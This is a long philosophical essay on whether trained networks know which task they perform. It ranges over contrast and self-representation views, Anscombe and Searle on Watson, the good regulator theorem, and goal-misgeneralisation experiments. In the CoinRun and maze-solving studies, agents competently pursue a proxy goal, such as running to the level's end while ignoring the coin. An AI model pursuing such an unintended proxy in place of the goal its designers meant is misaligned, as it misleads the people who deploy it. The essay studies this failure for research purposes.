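Suppose an engineer chooses driving, walking or route-finding at random, with equal probability, and trains a new network for that task alone. The uncertainty about the task, T, is again log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Let W be the finished weights, and suppose that each set of weights could have come from only one of the tasks. Anyone who examined the weights closely enough could then work out the task, so

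I(T; W) = H(T) − H(T | W) = 1.585 − 0 = 1.585 bits

Now take one of the finished networks and record its activations, A. Once the weights are known, there is no uncertainty left for the activations to remove:

I(T; A | W) = H(T | W) − H(T | W, A) = 0 − 0 = 0 bits

The second result is the contrast theorist's zero, and it is compatible with the first. The results are reversed for a single network that performs all three jobs. Its activations can give information about the current job, but its weights cannot, because they are the same whichever job it is doing.

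| Arrangement | Information about the task in the weights | Further information in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| One network for all three, with a different pattern of activity for each | 0 bits | 1.585 bits |

The reply refutes the claim that zero information in the activations means nothing in the network is specific to driving. It is less clear that the 1.585 bits are part of the network's own knowledge. They come from comparing networks from different training runs, and the driving network has no access to the others. Lantz could also print cards for blackjack, gin rummy and poker and pick one at random. The printing on that card would carry 1.585 bits about which game it was for, but it would not enable the card to distinguish the games.

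The driving network's weights are evidence of its past, as a tree's rings are, but they also produce its behaviour. Replacing them with weights for walking would change that behaviour completely. Knowledge can also exist while it is inactive. People still know their addresses when they are asleep, presumably because of lasting connections in their brains. But once awake, they can use an address to fill in a form or notice that a taxi has gone to the wrong street. The driving network's weights can only turn images into steering commands.

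*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?*, a blog post from the European research project REINS, makes a similar complaint. It describes AlphaGo's knowledge as entirely implicit, because the program can't communicate it and people can extract it only by playing against it. The claim about extraction now looks too strong, since Bush and colleagues read plans from the activations of a Sokoban agent. But the researchers, not the agent, read those plans, which supports the distinction between what an observer can learn from a network and what the network can do with the same information.

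The most reasonable conclusion is that the weights contain the network's knowledge of how to drive. Someone who can compare driving with walking can know the further fact that these weights are for driving.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) include an observer in their theory of regulation, which means keeping things within acceptable limits. They prove that the observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at regulation as having beliefs about its environment. They use a different idea of a model from the original good regulator theorem of 1970 and don't need its additional assumptions.

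In their setup, an agent has an internal state x, which determines its action, and the environment has a state y. The observer chooses a good set G, containing the combinations of x and y that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R inside G that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to an agent in state x the belief that the environment is in one of the states

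ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

A simplified thermostat, whose only internal states are "on" and "off", illustrates this. It succeeds if it keeps the room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches off when the temperature reaches 24 and on when it falls to 20. If the room starts at 20 degrees with the heating on, it will always be between 20 and 23 degrees when the thermostat is "on" and between 21 and 24 when it is "off". These combinations form a suitable R. An observer can therefore interpret a thermostat that is "on" as believing that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees.

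The attributed beliefs must also change sensibly after each action and sensor reading. The new belief must include every state that the old belief and the new evidence leave open. It may also include states they rule out, which amounts to forgetting. For example, when the thermostat detects 24 degrees, the reading gives the exact temperature, but the belief attributed to the "off" state is only that the temperature is between 21 and 24.

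The theorem supports the competence view less than it appears to. An observer can't infer the agent's goal from its success, because the observer has to choose G before the theorem applies. Virgo and colleagues emphasise that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that a different R gives different beliefs. The beliefs are also about the state of the environment, such as the temperature of the room or the position of the car, not about which task the agent is performing.

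Another obstacle is technical, because the proof covers only deterministic systems that stay within the good set indefinitely. The lane-keeping network sometimes needed a human to take over, so it doesn't strictly qualify if success means driving without help. Extending the result to systems with randomness isn't straightforward, according to the paper.

### Whether a thermostat knows its task

If doing a task well is enough for knowing it, then a thermostat knows its task. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the competence view.

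A competence theorist might reply that only learned competence counts as knowledge. This would exclude an ordinary thermostat, but not one that learns when the household gets up and adjusts the heating accordingly. It would also deny knowledge to a programmed machine that behaved exactly like one that learned. Shea's definition doesn't make this distinction, because designers can give a thermostat the task function of controlling the temperature.

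Ryle's condition excludes the ordinary thermostat, which corrects the temperature but never gets better at doing so. However, it also seems to exclude the driving network once its weights are fixed. Someone could apply the condition to the whole process of training and driving, but then the knowledge of how to drive would belong to that process rather than to the finished network.

A better reply is that competence comes in degrees. Virgo and colleagues allow for this by accepting that some models are trivial. Their extreme case is a doorstop, which has only one state. Under their theorem, an observer can attribute a belief to the doorstop, but the belief never changes, so there is little reason to take it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who rules out suspects one by one, and whose beliefs depend closely on what he finds. Lyre likewise treats a system's connection to the world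 as a matter of degree. The thermostat would then know how to control temperature only in a thin sense, while the driving network, whose activations vary with the shape of the road, would know how to drive in a richer one.

If knowledge comes in degrees, the comparison with thermostats is less of a problem for this view, but the degrees measure how finely a system responds to situations within its task. A thermostat with a thousand internal states could track the temperature very closely and still have no state that distinguished heating a room from any other job. Likewise, a better driving network may know more about how to drive without being any closer to knowing that it is driving.

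## The view that knowing a task requires representing oneself as doing it

The self-representation view holds that knowing a task means being able to use the fact that one is doing it for purposes beyond the task itself. People who are driving, for example, usually know that they are, and they can use that knowledge to turn down a drink, tell a caller they'll ring back, or wonder why they are heading for the office on a Saturday.

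The best argument for the view is that people can perform a task without knowing what it is. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person carries out by hand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the operator need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols he writes down are chess moves. He might produce excellent moves, and he might be able to tell chess from gin rummy when he sees other people playing, but he still doesn't know that he is taking part in a game of chess.

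### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?", in a particular sense, applies to it. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) distinguishes this sense from two others. Someone who asks why a man suddenly left a lecture is asking for his reasons, which is the sense Anscombe means. Someone who asks why the lights went out is asking for a cause, and someone who asks why a person thinks the cafeteria has french fries is asking for evidence. For Anscombe, the question can apply to an action even when the honest answer is "No reason".

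The question of why someone is doing something doesn't apply if he didn't know he was doing it. In an example from Frey (2023), Smith asks Jones why he is waking up the dog, and Jones can refuse the question by saying he had no idea he was doing so.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, refilling a house's water supply and, because someone has poisoned the source, poisoning the people who live there. She counts this as one action with four descriptions. If the man knows nothing about the poison, he is refilling the supply intentionally but not poisoning anyone intentionally. Whether he knows what he is doing therefore depends on how the action is described. Likewise, whether the driving network knows what it is doing depends on whether its action is described as outputting numbers, turning a wheel or keeping a car in its lane.

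Anscombe also claimed that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. She compared this to knowing the position of one's limbs, since nobody works out that a knee is bent from a tingle in it. Speaks describes a contrasting case, in which a patient sees in a mirror that a machine is moving her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is moving, but only as an onlooker would. By this standard, a network that recognised from its camera images that it was driving would also know this only as an onlooker. To know it as an agent does, the network would have to draw on whatever had set it driving, such as an instruction it was carrying out.

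The word "oneself" in the name of the view means that the system needs a representation of driving that concerns its own current activity. The system doesn't need to picture itself as an object in the world. Anscombe even held that the word "I" doesn't refer to anything, and *What am I and What am I doing?* argues that readers can't properly understand her account of action without that claim.

Many philosophers have doubted that people always have this knowledge. Speaks discusses someone who presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once and can't tell whether it has worked until he checks. If it has, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing it at the time. Kieran Setiya suggests a weaker principle, that anyone acting intentionally is doing at least one thing in the belief that he is doing it. The copier at least believes that he is writing. This means the self-representation view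 shouldn't require a trained system to be certain of success. It would be enough for the system to represent itself as trying to keep the car in its lane.

Anscombe's account supports the self-representation view only if "knowing what one is doing" means the same for a network as it ordinarily does for a person. She was describing intentional action, and a competence theorist can say that driving networks don't act intentionally but know their task in another way.

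### Searle on Watson

In 2011, IBM's question-answering program Watson beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The philosopher John Searle responded in the Wall Street Journal under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". *Is IBM's Watson a Machine That Thinks?* (2015) quotes his claim that Watson didn't understand its questions or answers, "nor that it was playing a game, nor that it won".

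His argument, which the blog post *Just FYI* reproduces at length, applies the Chinese room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could follow written instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols, and give answers as good as a native speaker's.
2. He would still understand no Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing, simply as a computer, that he lacks.
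4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding, and Watson understands nothing.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step, for example by arguing that the whole system of person, instructions and paper might understand what the person doesn't. The argument also can't be used to distinguish a system that knows its task from one that doesn't. It concludes that Watson didn't know it had won only because Watson supposedly understands nothing at all, and it would apply equally to any program, including one that announced its own victory.

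Part of Searle's case is about consciousness. In a 2014 review quoted in *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite* (2017), he wrote that a pocket calculator computes only relative to a conscious being who can interpret it. But consciousness and knowing one's task can each occur without the other. The operator of Turing's paper machine is fully conscious but doesn't know that he is playing chess. A driver lost in thought may go several miles without being conscious of driving, yet she can answer immediately if someone rings and asks what she is doing.

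There is a better argument for Searle's claim that Watson didn't know it had won *Jeopardy!*, one that doesn't depend on the Chinese room. Contestants sometimes bet part of their winnings, and a sensible bet depends on the scores, so Watson presumably had to track whether it was ahead. If that information affected nothing but its play, there is a good reason to say that Watson didn't know it had won, whether or not computers can understand anything.

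### Smith on reckoning and judgment

The late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a broader distinction, between reckoning and judgment, in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the same theme, he described reckoning as the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel. He included both systems that learn from data and older ones that follow programmed rules in this category. The University of Toronto's summary of the book describes judgment as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action.

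Smith's Scientific American article *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* lists several requirements for a system to have judgment. It must be oriented towards the world itself and not only towards its own inputs. It must distinguish appearance from reality and treat reality as the authority. It must also have something at stake and care about what it is thinking about. A person needs far less than this to know that they are driving.

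The requirement about appearance and reality is relevant to knowing a task. Suppose a car with the lane-keeping network is being carried on a transporter lorry. Its camera shows a road going by, and the network keeps issuing steering commands that don't affect where the car goes. A system that compared its commands with what happened next could discover that it only appeared to be driving. But this comparison would be a fairly simple calculation, so the useful part of Smith's requirement may not need judgment in his sense.

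Caring is a separate matter, though Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) connect it with knowledge in *Watson Still Can't Think*, using Watson's most famous mistake. Given a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto". It had learned from past games that categories are only a weak guide to the type of answer, because a clue in that category can ask for something like the Erie Canal. They say that a human sees at once when the category is relevant, and that things are relevant to people because things matter to them. This may be how people come to notice relevance, but it doesn't show that caring is necessary for it. An employee who doesn't care about his job can still know exactly what it is.

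### What would count as evidence

Anscombe's account and the surviving parts of Searle's and Smith's suggest four kinds of behaviour that would be evidence of task awareness.

The most obvious evidence that an agent represents itself as doing a task is that it can name the task. Someone who can answer "Why are you doing that?" accepts a description of what he is doing, and John McDowell, whom Ozaltun quotes, insists that he has this kind of knowledge only if the description is true. The agent's report must also change when the task changes. A driving network with a screen that always read "driving" would be right whenever it drove, but this would show very little about whether it represented itself as driving.

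A system gives better evidence when it notices that its task has changed or become impossible. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), following the philosopher Michael Bratman, lists tracking whether one's attempts succeed as one of the roles of intention. A system on the transporter lorry would show this by detecting that its steering had stopped working, even though the road looked normal.

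Anscombe also gives a reason to expect an agent to stop when its action becomes pointless. A man pumping water to fill a cistern can't accept that the water will never reach it and still be pumping for that purpose. If he carries on for the exercise, he has a different intention. But stopping is easy to imitate with a fixed rule. AlphaGo resigned the one game it lost to Lee Sedol in 2016 because its developers had programmed it to resign when it estimated that its chance of winning was below a set limit.

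The remaining mark is that the agent uses the fact that it is doing the task in other reasoning. A person who knows that she is driving can infer that she will have to park, that she shouldn't read her messages and that her passenger can't also be using the car. Engineers could program any one of these inferences, but anticipating all of them would be much harder, so an agent's success with new ones would be the most persuasive evidence.

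An engineer could build in each kind of behaviour separately, so it also matters whether they have a common source. Experimenters could test this by copying the state that seems to represent the task from a walking run into a driving run, as in Geiger and colleagues' adding example. If the system has task awareness, it should then report that it is walking, treat the road and steering wheel as unexpected, and plan as a walker would. If only the report changes, the state is probably just a label for the task.

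A system could have task awareness without being able to show it, as a completely paralysed person can know that he is trying to move. But besides lacking a way to show task awareness, the lane-keeping network can't compare what it tried to do with what happened, because it works from one image at a time.

### A switch between two tasks

The self-representation view and the contrast view disagree most clearly about very simple devices. An example would be a machine with wheels and legs, and separate networks for driving and walking. A sensor flips a switch that connects the driving network on smooth ground and the walking network on rough ground.

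The switch's position counts as a task representation. It identifies the task perfectly, so it gets the highest possible score on Nam and colleagues' measure. On the contrast view, the machine knows which task it is performing.

A machine might have a switch that connects one network for driving and another for walking. The claim that this machine knows its task is about as hard to believe as the claim that a thermostat does. The switch uses the difference between driving and walking only to connect a network, and it represents a setting rather than an activity. If somebody crossed the wires, the machine would walk with its switch set to driving, and nothing in it would detect the mistake.

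A contrast theorist could require finer distinctions, but a switch with a hundred positions has the same defect, as does Lantz's very large card. The theorist could instead require that the machine be able to use the distinction for other purposes. This would rule out the switch, but the self-representation theorist already requires the same thing.

The example also causes some trouble for the self-representation view. Engineers could connect the switch to a lamp marked "driving", then to a sensor that checks which motors are turning, then to a program that plans when to recharge. With enough additions the machine would pass most of the tests above, and it would be hard to say which addition had made it aware of its task. Task awareness therefore probably comes in degrees, as competence does, but the degree depends on how widely a system can use the fact that it is driving rather than on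 how well it drives.

The two views also overlap, because a system can't notice that it isn't driving unless it can represent not driving. Task awareness thus requires at least a minimal contrast. The contrast could be between driving and failing to drive, so a second task isn't necessary. A system trained only to drive could in principle meet this condition if it had a memory and could do something besides steer.

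### Animals and infants

A dog fetching a stick and an infant reaching for a toy seem to know what they are doing, though neither could describe it. Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions they can't express. She pointed out that people naturally ask why a cat is crouching and slinking along, and answer that it is stalking a bird. Searle also attributed mental states to domestic animals, but *Commentary/Searle*, a response to his 1980 paper, objected that there was no very convincing evidence for them. If the self-representation view implied that only creatures with language can know what they are doing, many people would reasonably reject it.

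The best reply is that the view requires a usable representation, which need not be a sentence. Of the four marks, only naming clearly needs language. An infant whose toy rolls under a sofa may stop reaching and look to a parent for help. She then seems to be using the fact that her attempt has failed, and using it for something other than reaching.

This reply could make the view too easy to satisfy. A cat stops stalking when the bird flies away, but the bird's absence might end the stalking automatically, as a warm room makes a thermostat switch off the heating. A better test would leave the bird in sight but make it impossible to catch. If a cat that has learned about windows sees a bird through the glass, gives up stalking it and goes to the door, its behaviour is harder to explain as a response to the bird alone. Some animals would probably fail tests like this, and the view would then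 imply that they act skilfully without knowing what they are doing. That seems acceptable for a spider building a web, but much less so for a dog.

Anscombe's point about descriptions makes this consequence less severe. A cat may know that it is trying to get that bird without knowing that it is hunting, which is a more general concept that also covers chasing mice and other prey. Likewise, a driving system could represent itself as keeping between two painted lines without knowing that this is driving.

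## Which task a system is performing when training does not separate the candidates

A system can know which task it is performing only if there is a fact about which task that is, and training doesn't always supply one. Suppose engineers train a steering network on recordings from a convoy, where every image shows a car ahead in the middle of the lane. "Keep to the lane" and "follow the car ahead" then give the same steering command for every image. The training error depends only on the commands, so the network gets the same error whichever rule it has learned.

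The two rules call for different steering when the car ahead takes an exit. Keeping to the lane means steering straight on, while following the car means steering, say, six degrees to the right. The network might also have learned the average of the two rules, which would work perfectly in the convoy but would steer three degrees to the right here, towards the barrier between the motorway and the exit. An engineer who had only seen the network drive in the convoy couldn't tell which of the three rules it had learned.

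It can be similarly unclear which task a trained driving network is performing. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studied leading networks for the driving simulator CARLA. Nearly all of them relied on a strong bias towards following target points, which mark the planned route, to recover from sideways drift. A network that steers back into its lane may therefore be heading for the next target point rather than keeping to the lane.

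### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created this kind of ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" required the same moves.

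The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still explains the idea with this experiment.

The agent did get the coin slightly more often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, which could mean that the coin had some influence on its behavior. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that a small advantage of this kind could instead arise because a trained agent is better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

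When the coin was in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more random levels helped further. The coin didn't have to appear in every position during training. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins appeared only in the rightmost fifth of each training level, but the agent learned to collect them anywhere.

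"Go to the end" could mean moving right or reaching the wall, because every training level ended at a wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back to it, but theirs kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. So the agent's actions followed the direction right, while the critic's estimates followed the wall, although both outputs came from the same training and shared most of their lower layers.

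No test of this kind rules out every alternative. The permeable wall test can distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall", but it can't distinguish "move right" from "move away from the start". Telling each further pair of candidate tasks apart requires a situation in which the two tasks would lead to different actions.

### Inside a maze-solving network

The same team trained agents to find cheese in mazes. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese had always been in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the path to it diverged from the path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. In many of the others, it headed for the corner.

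The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the paths split, even after the team controlled for the number of steps between them. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. "Go to the cheese if it looks near, and otherwise head for the corner" is therefore a better description of the task than either goal alone, though still a rough one.

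The team then looked for activations that track the cheese's position. About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, each of which roughly maps the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers copied their values from one maze into another. When the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, this changed the agent's most likely move where the paths diverge in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent of cases.

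By raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, the researchers could often send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze and past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top-right corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

As with the Sokoban agent's plans, these interventions show that the network uses the information, but not that it represents its task. The channels help explain how the agent reaches the cheese when it does, but the same network also walks to an empty corner, and examining its internals did not show that either was its real goal.

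### How many separating cases training needs

If all training situations are like the convoy, training can't rule out the wrong task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a short proof. Suppose that in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for the intended goal and for some other goal. An agent that pursues the other goal skilfully everywhere then also behaves ideally for the intended goal in training, so a training method that guarantees only ideal behaviour in training could produce this agent.

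Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, extended the analysis to training in which separating cases are merely rare. They call the unintended goal a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Let α be the proportion of training levels that do distinguish the goals, and let scores run from 0 to 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

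average loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

Real training never finds exactly the best policy. If it stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best, and α, the share of levels that separate the goals, is no greater than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy. This can happen, for example, when ε is 0.02 and only 1 per cent of levels separate the goals.

The theorem shows only that this can happen, but it did happen in the team's experiments. In one maze game the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another the agent had to collect keys to open chests. In both, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated the candidates. In a third game, with cheese on a dish, about 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every game.

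Their remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so an adversary that selects for high regret will keep choosing those levels. The strongest version of this method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels they tested, down to 0.001 per cent. With no separating levels, the method succeeded only if the adversary could create them by editing other levels.

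Cases that separate the candidate tasks may be useful even when they carry no reward. In the 2023 *CoinRun* study, a specially designed agent kept learning in levels where the coin had been moved, without being told what earned points there. The study reports that the agent learned the intended goal.

Agents' choices follow a pattern even when training leaves them open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, with either one goal or two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 different pairs. Training had never included a choice between two objects, so it had not specified which one to reach. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in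 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. Many agents also kept some attraction to the features of their first goal after training on a second.

These preferences depend on details that nobody chose with the task in mind. Brown and Young's agents tended to rely more on shape than colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. If the designers had said only "go to the yellow line", neither choice would clearly be a mistake.

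### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have argued about the same problem since the 1980s, usually using the example of a frog. A frog flicks out its tongue when its visual system enters a certain state. Flies cause this state, but so do other small, dark, moving things, such as a pellet thrown by an experimenter. The state might represent a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the general difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state represents whatever causes it, the frog's state represents "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. But representations can be wrong, so a theory has to explain why the state represents only some of its causes. Fodor thought evolution couldn't explain this, because where all the small dark moving things are flies, a frog that hunts flies and a frog that hunts small dark moving things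 eat the same things and leave the same number of offspring.

Others have tried to defend the evolutionary answer. Ruth Millikan looks at what snapping had to achieve for frogs to survive. It had to bring in food, so on her account the frog is mistaken about the pellet. Karen Neander thinks the frog has detected the pellet correctly, because its visual system is built to respond to small, dark, moving things.

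CoinRun divides these theories in much the same way. An agent that reached the end of a level without a coin would have earned nothing, so getting the coin explains why training strengthened the agent's behaviour. On a theory like Millikan's, the agent's task would be to get coins, and it would fail when it ran past one. Shea's account of task functions can support a similar answer, since it also depends on which outcomes learning stabilised. On a theory closer to Neander's, which depends on what the agent responds to, the agent's task would be to move right, and it would do so very well.

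Experiments can't settle which of these answers is right, because both sides agree on what the agent does. The same is true of the frog, which everyone agrees will eat pellets. Testing a system where the candidate rules lead to different behavior can show which rule it follows, but whether following that rule counts as an error depends on the standard, which could be the reward, the designers' intention or the system's own dispositions.

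### When two tasks reduce to each other

The question of which task a system is performing may sometimes have no answer. The LessWrong post *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y* argues that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". The post criticizes claims such as that a program isn't writing poetry because it is only predicting words.

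The post borrows the idea of reduction from computer science. Task X reduces to task Y if, for every machine A that does Y, there is another machine B such that:

1. B does X by interacting with A.
2. A and B together use not much more time, energy or other resources to do X than A uses to do Y.

In the computational version, a task is a way of transforming information, and the resources are things like memory and computing time. In the physical version, which is preferred in the post, a task is a way of changing the state of the world, and the resources include money and hardware.

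For example, someone with a machine that finds the largest number in a list can use it to find the smallest, or the reverse, by flipping the sign of every input and then of the result. It would be silly to say the machine really finds the largest number and only seems to find the smallest. The post's own example is Google Maps, which literally only lights up pixels but counts as finding a route to the pub because someone can use it to find one with very little extra effort.

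Keeping to the lane and following the car ahead reduce to each other trivially in the convoy, because they give the same commands there, but not on open roads. A car-following machine could keep to a lane on an open road only if something in front of it were already doing so, and building that would require solving the whole lane-keeping problem. Likewise, nobody can easily turn a machine that moves right into one that collects coins wherever they are. So the argument doesn't show that the question about CoinRun is meaningless, unless the task covers only levels with the coin at the end.

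The best objection in the comments is that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. When they match only partly, the two descriptions predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations, which can matter a lot if the stakes are high. The reply is that every description fails somewhere. People say that a desktop computer multiplies matrices, even though it wouldn't inside the sun's corona, because they assume normal conditions. "This desktop writes music" could rest on a similar assumption.

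A further comment answers that the real disputes concern cases between everyday conditions and extremes such as the sun. Godot, a program for making video games, uses shortcuts to produce convincing light in ordinary scenes. Someone who took it for a simulator of light would make bad predictions about a scene full of odd reflective and translucent materials. CoinRun is a similar case, because a level with the coin halfway along is not an extreme environment. A proviso that excluded such a level would leave out what a user needs to know.

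The criterion also defines what a machine does by what someone could use it for. This works well for calculators and phones, but it is less helpful for asking whether a system knows its task. A person could use the CoinRun agent to find the right-hand end of a level, but we couldn't infer from that use what the agent itself represents.

### Whether language models only predict the next token

The same question applies to language models, which produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Much of their training consists of predicting the next token in existing text, and critics often conclude that this is all the models do. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that these critics are confusing levels.

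He compares models with people. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, partly by giving them brains that, on one influential theory, learn by predicting what their senses will register next. But a person doing a sum is thinking about carrying the one, not about reproduction or predicting sensations. She is also unaware of the patterns of nerve activity underlying her thinking. For a language model, the company that designed it corresponds to evolution, next-token prediction to sensory prediction, whatever reasoning it has learned to the person's arithmetic, and the numerical operations that implement this reasoning to nerve activity.

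His evidence for the lowest level is a study by Anthropic researchers of how their model Claude predicts line breaks. The model has to track how far along the line it is. It represents this position on a helix in a six-dimensional space and compares it with the line's length using an operation like rotation. Even though the task is next-token prediction, the computation does not resemble a table of which tokens usually follow which.

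This is a good argument against inferring a model's inner workings from its training objective, but it doesn't show that "predicting text" and "doing arithmetic" always describe one activity at different levels, as "moving his arm" and "pumping water" do for Anscombe's man. Suppose a model reads a worksheet by a pupil who has got the first nine multiplications wrong. It should give another wrong answer if its task is to predict the text, and the right answer if its task is to do the arithmetic. On an ordinary textbook the two tasks call for the same answers, so training on textbooks alone wouldn't separate them. Finding out which task a given model performs on the worksheet requires testing it, and its later training, which usually rewards helpful and correct answers, is likely to affect the result.

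A written instruction doesn't remove the problem entirely. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model agent that had to reach a goal square in a small grid. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time. In another version the key had no use, but the agent was still drawn to it and succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time, less often than in the same setting without a key. The suggested explanation is that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the task in the prompt.

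### Whether a determinate task needs contrast

Two candidate tasks are different only if they would call for different actions in some possible situation, but that situation need not occur in training. The CoinRun agent had never encountered a permeable wall in training, and it went through every one it reached when tested. Its training had left open whether it would move right or go to the wall, but its finished weights made it move right. In other cases, such as the maze network, the weights don't implement one simple task, and an accurate description of the task may be long and include exceptions.

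Contrast in training makes the intended task a more likely result, but only if it separates the candidate tasks. Suppose the convoy network also learns to walk, with a signal indicating which task to do. It might then have an internal state that perfectly separates driving from walking, and so pass the test for task discrimination. The contrast view would credit it with knowing that it was driving, which seems fair. But the network would still never have seen the car ahead leave the lane, so nobody could yet say whether its driving consisted of keeping to a lane or following a car. A few recordings in which the car ahead takes an exit would help, even though they involve only driving.

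Those recordings would not give the network knowledge of its task either. Training on them would penalise it for following the car off the motorway, but it could avoid the penalty by responding only to the lane markings. Training that distinguishes between similar tasks is therefore a good way to settle which task a system performs, but a system can have a determinate task without representing what it is, as Shea's theory also allows.

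## What the theorems say about one goal and many

A system that can succeed at a task without representing it may still need to hold other information. Several theorems give conditions under which a system must hold such information. Most of these conditions involve a variety of goals, so the theorems bear on the contrast view.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps a system under control, as a control tower does with air traffic. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", meaning that it shares the system's structure and is therefore a model of it. They concluded that the brain, too, must learn by forming models of its environment.

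They proved much less than this. Their proof concerns a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator whose response R can depend on that state, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, which means that the outcome is as predictable as possible. The argument has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to one outcome and sometimes a response that leads to another. If it always gave the response leading to whichever outcome is more common overall, the entropy would fall, so it wasn't optimal.
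2. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only if the outcome is the same either way. This variation is pointless, and the simplest optimal regulator does without it.

The simplest optimal regulator therefore always responds to the same state in the same way. Its response R is a function of the state S, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

The standard criticism of the good regulator theorem is that it requires far too little of a model. Suppose wind pushes on a parked car from the left or the right, and the handbrake holds the car still either way. The simplest optimal regulator always applies the handbrake. Its response is a function of the wind, so it counts as a model of the wind, even though the response never changes. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the result to regulators that see only part of the system, but accepts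 that a good regulator might respond identically to everything. It also notes that such theorems concern behaviour and establish almost nothing about a regulator's internal structure.

### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, wrote that the 1970 paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) describes conditions under which a regulator really must build a model.

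His regulator receives information in two rounds. It first gets an observation X, which is evidence about the state S, and stores a summary M of it. It then gets a second input Y and chooses an action using only M and Y. The second input in effect chooses which game the regulator is playing, since the best action in a given state can depend on Y. Wentworth assumes that the regulator plays optimally, and that M holds as little information as optimal play allows. For simplicity, he also assumes that there is only one optimal way to play. The proof then goes as follows:

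1. If two observations give the same probabilities for S, the best action is the same in every game. A minimal summary doesn't distinguish these observations.
2. If two observations give different probabilities for S, and the set of games is rich enough, the best action differs in at least one game.
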